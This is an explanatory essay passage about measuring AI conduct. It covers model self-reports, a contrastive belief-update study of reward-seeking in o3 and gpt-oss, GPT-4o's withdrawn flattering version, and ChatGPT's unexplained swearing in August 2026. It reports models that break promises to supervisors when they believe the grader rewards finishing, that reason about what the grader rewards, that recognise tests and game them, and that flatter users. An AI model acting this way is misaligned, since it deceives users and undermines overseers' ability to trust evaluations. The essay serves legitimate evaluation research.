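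The commercial models' ratings were coherent. Prama and colleagues predicted each rating from the other 463, using the way traits go together in fictional characters, and the predictions correlated with the real ratings at between 0.76 and 0.87. But training on many stories should be enough to produce this coherence, just as a novelist could fill in the questionnaire consistently for a saint. Several open models gave noisier and odder answers. Qwen2.5 32B's dominant traits included "genocidal", "traitorous" and "demonic", but these ratings are weak evidence that it wants to kill people.

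Prama and colleagues compared the models' self-rated profiles with their known failures and found a gap between how the models describe themselves and how they behave. Models that rate themselves as precise make things up, models that rate themselves as obedient disobey when they act as agents, and sycophancy complicates the models' self-ratings as kind. The researchers conclude that the same training shapes both the self-ratings and the behaviour, so the self-ratings are not neutral measurements of the behaviour.

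Self-reports are probably least useful for sycophancy. A sycophantic model's training inclines it to give whatever answer the user seems to want, even when the question is whether it flatters people. It might admit to flattery when a worried user asks and deny it when an admirer does, with no change to its weights.

Self-reports could still help detect a change if they shifted along with conduct, and there is a little evidence that they sometimes do. After OpenAI's researchers rewarded o3-mini for inaccurate answers, its written reasoning began to mention a "bad boy persona". But Grok's accounts of its own instructions in May 2025 contradicted one another within a day or so. A change in how a model describes itself is a reason to test its conduct, but it can't replace the test.

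### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Even a reliable measurement of conduct can't distinguish a model that does what its developer wants from one that does whatever earns a high score, as long as the scoring rewards what the developer wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to tell the two apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They changed what a model believed about its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, and checked whether its conduct changed to match.

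The researchers began with two copies of the same model. They fine-tuned one on invented documents, written to look like ordinary training text, in which the grader wants one thing and the users or developers want another. They fine-tuned the other on matching documents with the preferences reversed. Both copies then did the same task under the same instructions. If the grader's supposed preferences don't influence the model, the two copies should behave alike in this respect. The more each copy's behavior follows the grader's preferences as described in its documents, the more reward-seeking the model is.

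Højmark and colleagues had two reasons not to state the grader's preference in the prompt, though doing so would have taken much less work. The beliefs were false and often silly (one was that OpenAI's leadership insists on a particular style of loop in code), so a model that read them in a prompt would probably not believe them. A capable model might also recognise such a prompt as a test and do what it thought the testers hoped to see.

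In one experiment, a model had to choose between keeping a promise to its supervisor and breaking it to finish a task. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finished tasks while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The team used two checkpoints (saved versions of the weights) of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, taken from a training run with no safety training.

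| Checkpoint of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended far more than the other checkpoint's on what it predicted would earn a reward, and this was often explicit in its written reasoning. The 9 per cent figure alone would make it look like the more honest of the two.

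The team found the same trend in a less dramatic setting. Across 14 coding evaluations, they used documents to instil beliefs about who preferred which harmless style habits, such as double quotation marks. As training went on, the model sided increasingly with the grader against users and developers. When the documents gave conflicting preferences to two other parties and left the grader out, its choices changed comparatively little. This control suggests that the model had not simply become more responsive to documents of any kind. The method also picked out a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, that people outside the team had trained to cheat. Its average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

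On the early checkpoint, however, both sets of documents made the model break its promise much less often than it had before reading either, perhaps because reading so much about honesty made it more likely to consider honesty. Comparing the two copies removes an effect that both share, but the individual percentages are a poor guide to how the untouched model behaves. Some models also recognised the conflict as a test. In one transcript, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. A low score is therefore weaker evidence than a high one. Since these checkpoints had no safety training, the figures do not describe the o3 that customers used.

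### What the test could have shown about a flattering model

HH, the GPT-4o version that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, flattered people. It may simply have had a habit of approval, or it may have been trying to score well with whoever rated its answers, or to give users what it thought they wanted. All three would produce much the same screenshots. A contrastive test could distinguish them. Persona vectors by themselves would not, though they could show that the model's internal activity had moved towards sycophancy.

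| What drives the flattery | Copy told that raters reward flattery and users want candour | Copy told that raters reward candour and users want flattery |
|---|---|---|
| A habit | Flatters | Flatters |
| Seeking a high rating | Flatters | Is candid |
| Serving users' apparent wishes | Is candid | Flatters |

In April 2025, users' thumbs-up ratings fed one of the reward signals, so "what the user wants" and "what scores well" were partly the same thing. The test's invented documents would have to separate the two, for instance by describing training in which the only scores that count come from specialists who read the conversations afterwards.

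Training on approval most likely produces a habit of flattery, since it makes flattering answers more probable whether or not the model represents a grader. Højmark and colleagues reserve the term "reward-seeking" for models that do represent one. They also suggest that a model may rely on rules of thumb about satisfying users in ordinary chat and reason about graders only in tasks that resemble its training.

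A habit of siding with users would still count as a value if it held across topics, prompts and personas. In the contrastive test, a model with this habit would keep flattering people after learning that nobody rewarded flattery, while a model that sought high ratings might stop and switch to something else it believed raters liked. If OpenAI ran the test on both HH and GG, the March version, it could also learn whether the update had strengthened an old habit or introduced a new aim. Nobody outside OpenAI can run the test, because it requires fine-tuning the models' weights.

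### ChatGPT's swearing in August 2026

The swearing that ChatGPT's users noticed in August 2026 is a good case for these tests because nobody has explained it. Jordan News' *ChatGPT uses profanity more frequently as users notice sudden shift*, which relays a Business Insider report, describes a recipe with an expletive in the line about thinly sliced green onions. Another user got a suggestion for "big ass kolaches", a kind of filled pastry. Graham Barlow wrote in TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs* that the chatbot used the f-word about a character's actions while they were discussing an animated series. Barlow had written "God damn" earlier in the conversation but nothing stronger.

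Two public events happened around the time of the complaints. On 6 August, OpenAI announced new models for ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna would become the default for free users that week, and Plus and Pro subscribers got a version of GPT-5.6 Sol tuned for everyday chat. On 18 August, OpenAI revised its Model Spec. Barlow's article, published two days later, suggested that the Model Spec was the reason.

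The revision's timing and content both make it a poor explanation. The Jordanian news site Khaberni (2026) was already reporting on 18 August that users had noticed the swearing over the previous two weeks. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list changes about teenagers, false premises, and the model's capabilities and limits, along with "a few other small changes", but do not mention swearing. The rule on swearing was not new either. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) already had a guideline to avoid swearing, which context could override, as when a user asks for a realistic pirate. OpenAI had published the same example in February 2025. The company might have trained the August models on an unreleased draft of the revision, but the listed changes would still not explain the green onions.

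The new models fit the timing much better. That still leaves several explanations, because a new model can come with new weights, a new system prompt or both. In January 2026 OpenAI changed ChatGPT's tone through the prompt alone, rewriting the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant to make the default personality "more conversational" and better at adapting its tone to the context. Such an instruction could lead a model to swear with people who swear. Training could have the same result if a reward signal meant to encourage a natural, human style happened to favour answers with expletives, as another reward signal had favoured answers that mentioned goblins.

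Mirroring clearly played some part. Alexis Boger, who got the kolaches, joked about having broken ChatGPT because it had started to copy Boger's own "profanity-laced style". The Model Spec allows this, since a user's manner is one of the cues that can override a guideline. But users swore at ChatGPT before August too, so if mirroring explains the rise, something must have made the model more likely to mirror them. That again suggests a change in the weights or the prompt. A serving fault is unlikely, because it would not produce such well-chosen words.

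The rise may also have been smaller than it seemed. ChatGPT had sworn occasionally for a long time, and nobody has published a rate for July or August. Once people had read about the swearing, they would have noticed and shared examples they would have ignored in June. Boger thought the swearing tapered off after a while, which could mean that OpenAI had adjusted something or that the novelty had passed.

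TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* (2026) covers a November report from Vals which found that newer models swear more. Its author, Connor Frank, told *The Economist* that models swear "when stuck, and mostly to themselves". Such a trend makes it a little more plausible that new weights were the cause in August, but swearing to itself over a failed task is different behaviour for a model from swearing at someone who wants a recipe.

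Whatever its cause, the swearing looks more like the goblins than like GPT-4o's flattery, since removing the expletive doesn't change how much green onion the recipe calls for. The swearing would be closer to a change of values if the new model had also become ruder to people or less careful about who was reading. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the August models, reports tests for hateful, sexual and violent content, among others, but lists none for swearing or tone.

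### What an outsider could check

Outsiders could have settled some of these questions while the August models were in service, and can still settle one of them.

| Question about the swearing | Evidence that would answer it | Who has the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Did it increase in August? | Conversations from before and after the new models arrived | Users, in their saved chats |
| Did it depend on the user's language? | The same requests in polite and coarse wording | Anyone, while the model was in service |
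| Did memory or a chosen personality matter? | Replies to new accounts with default settings | Anyone, while the model was in service |
| Did the weights or the prompt cause it? | Old and new weights, each under the old and new prompts | OpenAI |
| Did a reward favour it? | Training scores for answers with and without expletives | OpenAI |
| Did OpenAI correct it? | The record of changes to the prompt and the model | OpenAI |

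Saved chats are the most neglected of these sources. ChatGPT's users can export their histories, so a few hundred volunteers could supply replies from both July and August. Researchers could count the expletives ChatGPT used before the user had sworn, which would separate unprompted swearing from copying the user. Volunteers who joined because ChatGPT had sworn at them would bias the result, so recruiters would do better not to mention swearing.

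OpenAI's rollout also left a natural comparison group, because the company kept the July versions of GPT-5.6 in Codex and ChatGPT Work, its products for programming and office tasks. If swearing rose only in ordinary chat, the August models or their prompt would be the likely cause, but if it rose everywhere, something else would have to explain it. People ask for different things in the two settings, so researchers would have to compare the change in each rather than the raw rates.

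Any such study would need a lot of replies. If ChatGPT swore in 1 reply in 200, a tester would need about 600 replies to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one example, so a test with a dozen recipes can't show that the swearing has stopped. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 0.5 to 1 per cent between two versions, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the tester would need roughly 4,700 replies from each.

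Testing the right model is also difficult. OpenAI said that the August version of Sol would be available only in ChatGPT's ordinary chat, so a researcher who tested "GPT-5.6 Sol" in Codex would have tested different weights under the same name. GPT-5.6 Luna was the free model for only about nine weeks before GPT-6 Luna replaced it on 7 October. The *New York Times* could replay Grok's old instructions because xAI had published its prompts, but people who study ChatGPT have mostly had to rely on leaks.

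OpenAI has better tools for detecting changes. According to its notes, it withdrew a version of o4-mini in June 2025, less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. The same notes show that monitoring can miss things. In January 2026 OpenAI accidentally reduced how long GPT-5.2 reasoned on its "Extended" setting, and it restored the old level only on 4 February. Users who complained during those weeks that the model had become lazier would have been right, although its weights need not have changed.

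OpenAI declined to comment on the swearing to Business Insider and appears to have offered no explanation since. It has said more about flattery. On 29 October it updated GPT-6 Luna to give shorter and less flattering answers, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026). OpenAI's tests showed that the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six measures, and that its average answer to a set of health questions was about 12 per cent shorter. OpenAI published no figures or sample conversations showing the reduction in flattery. Anyone who gave ChatGPT a fixed set of good and bad plans in mid-October could check for the reduction by repeating them now, but anyone starting today would need OpenAI to supply the earlier version.
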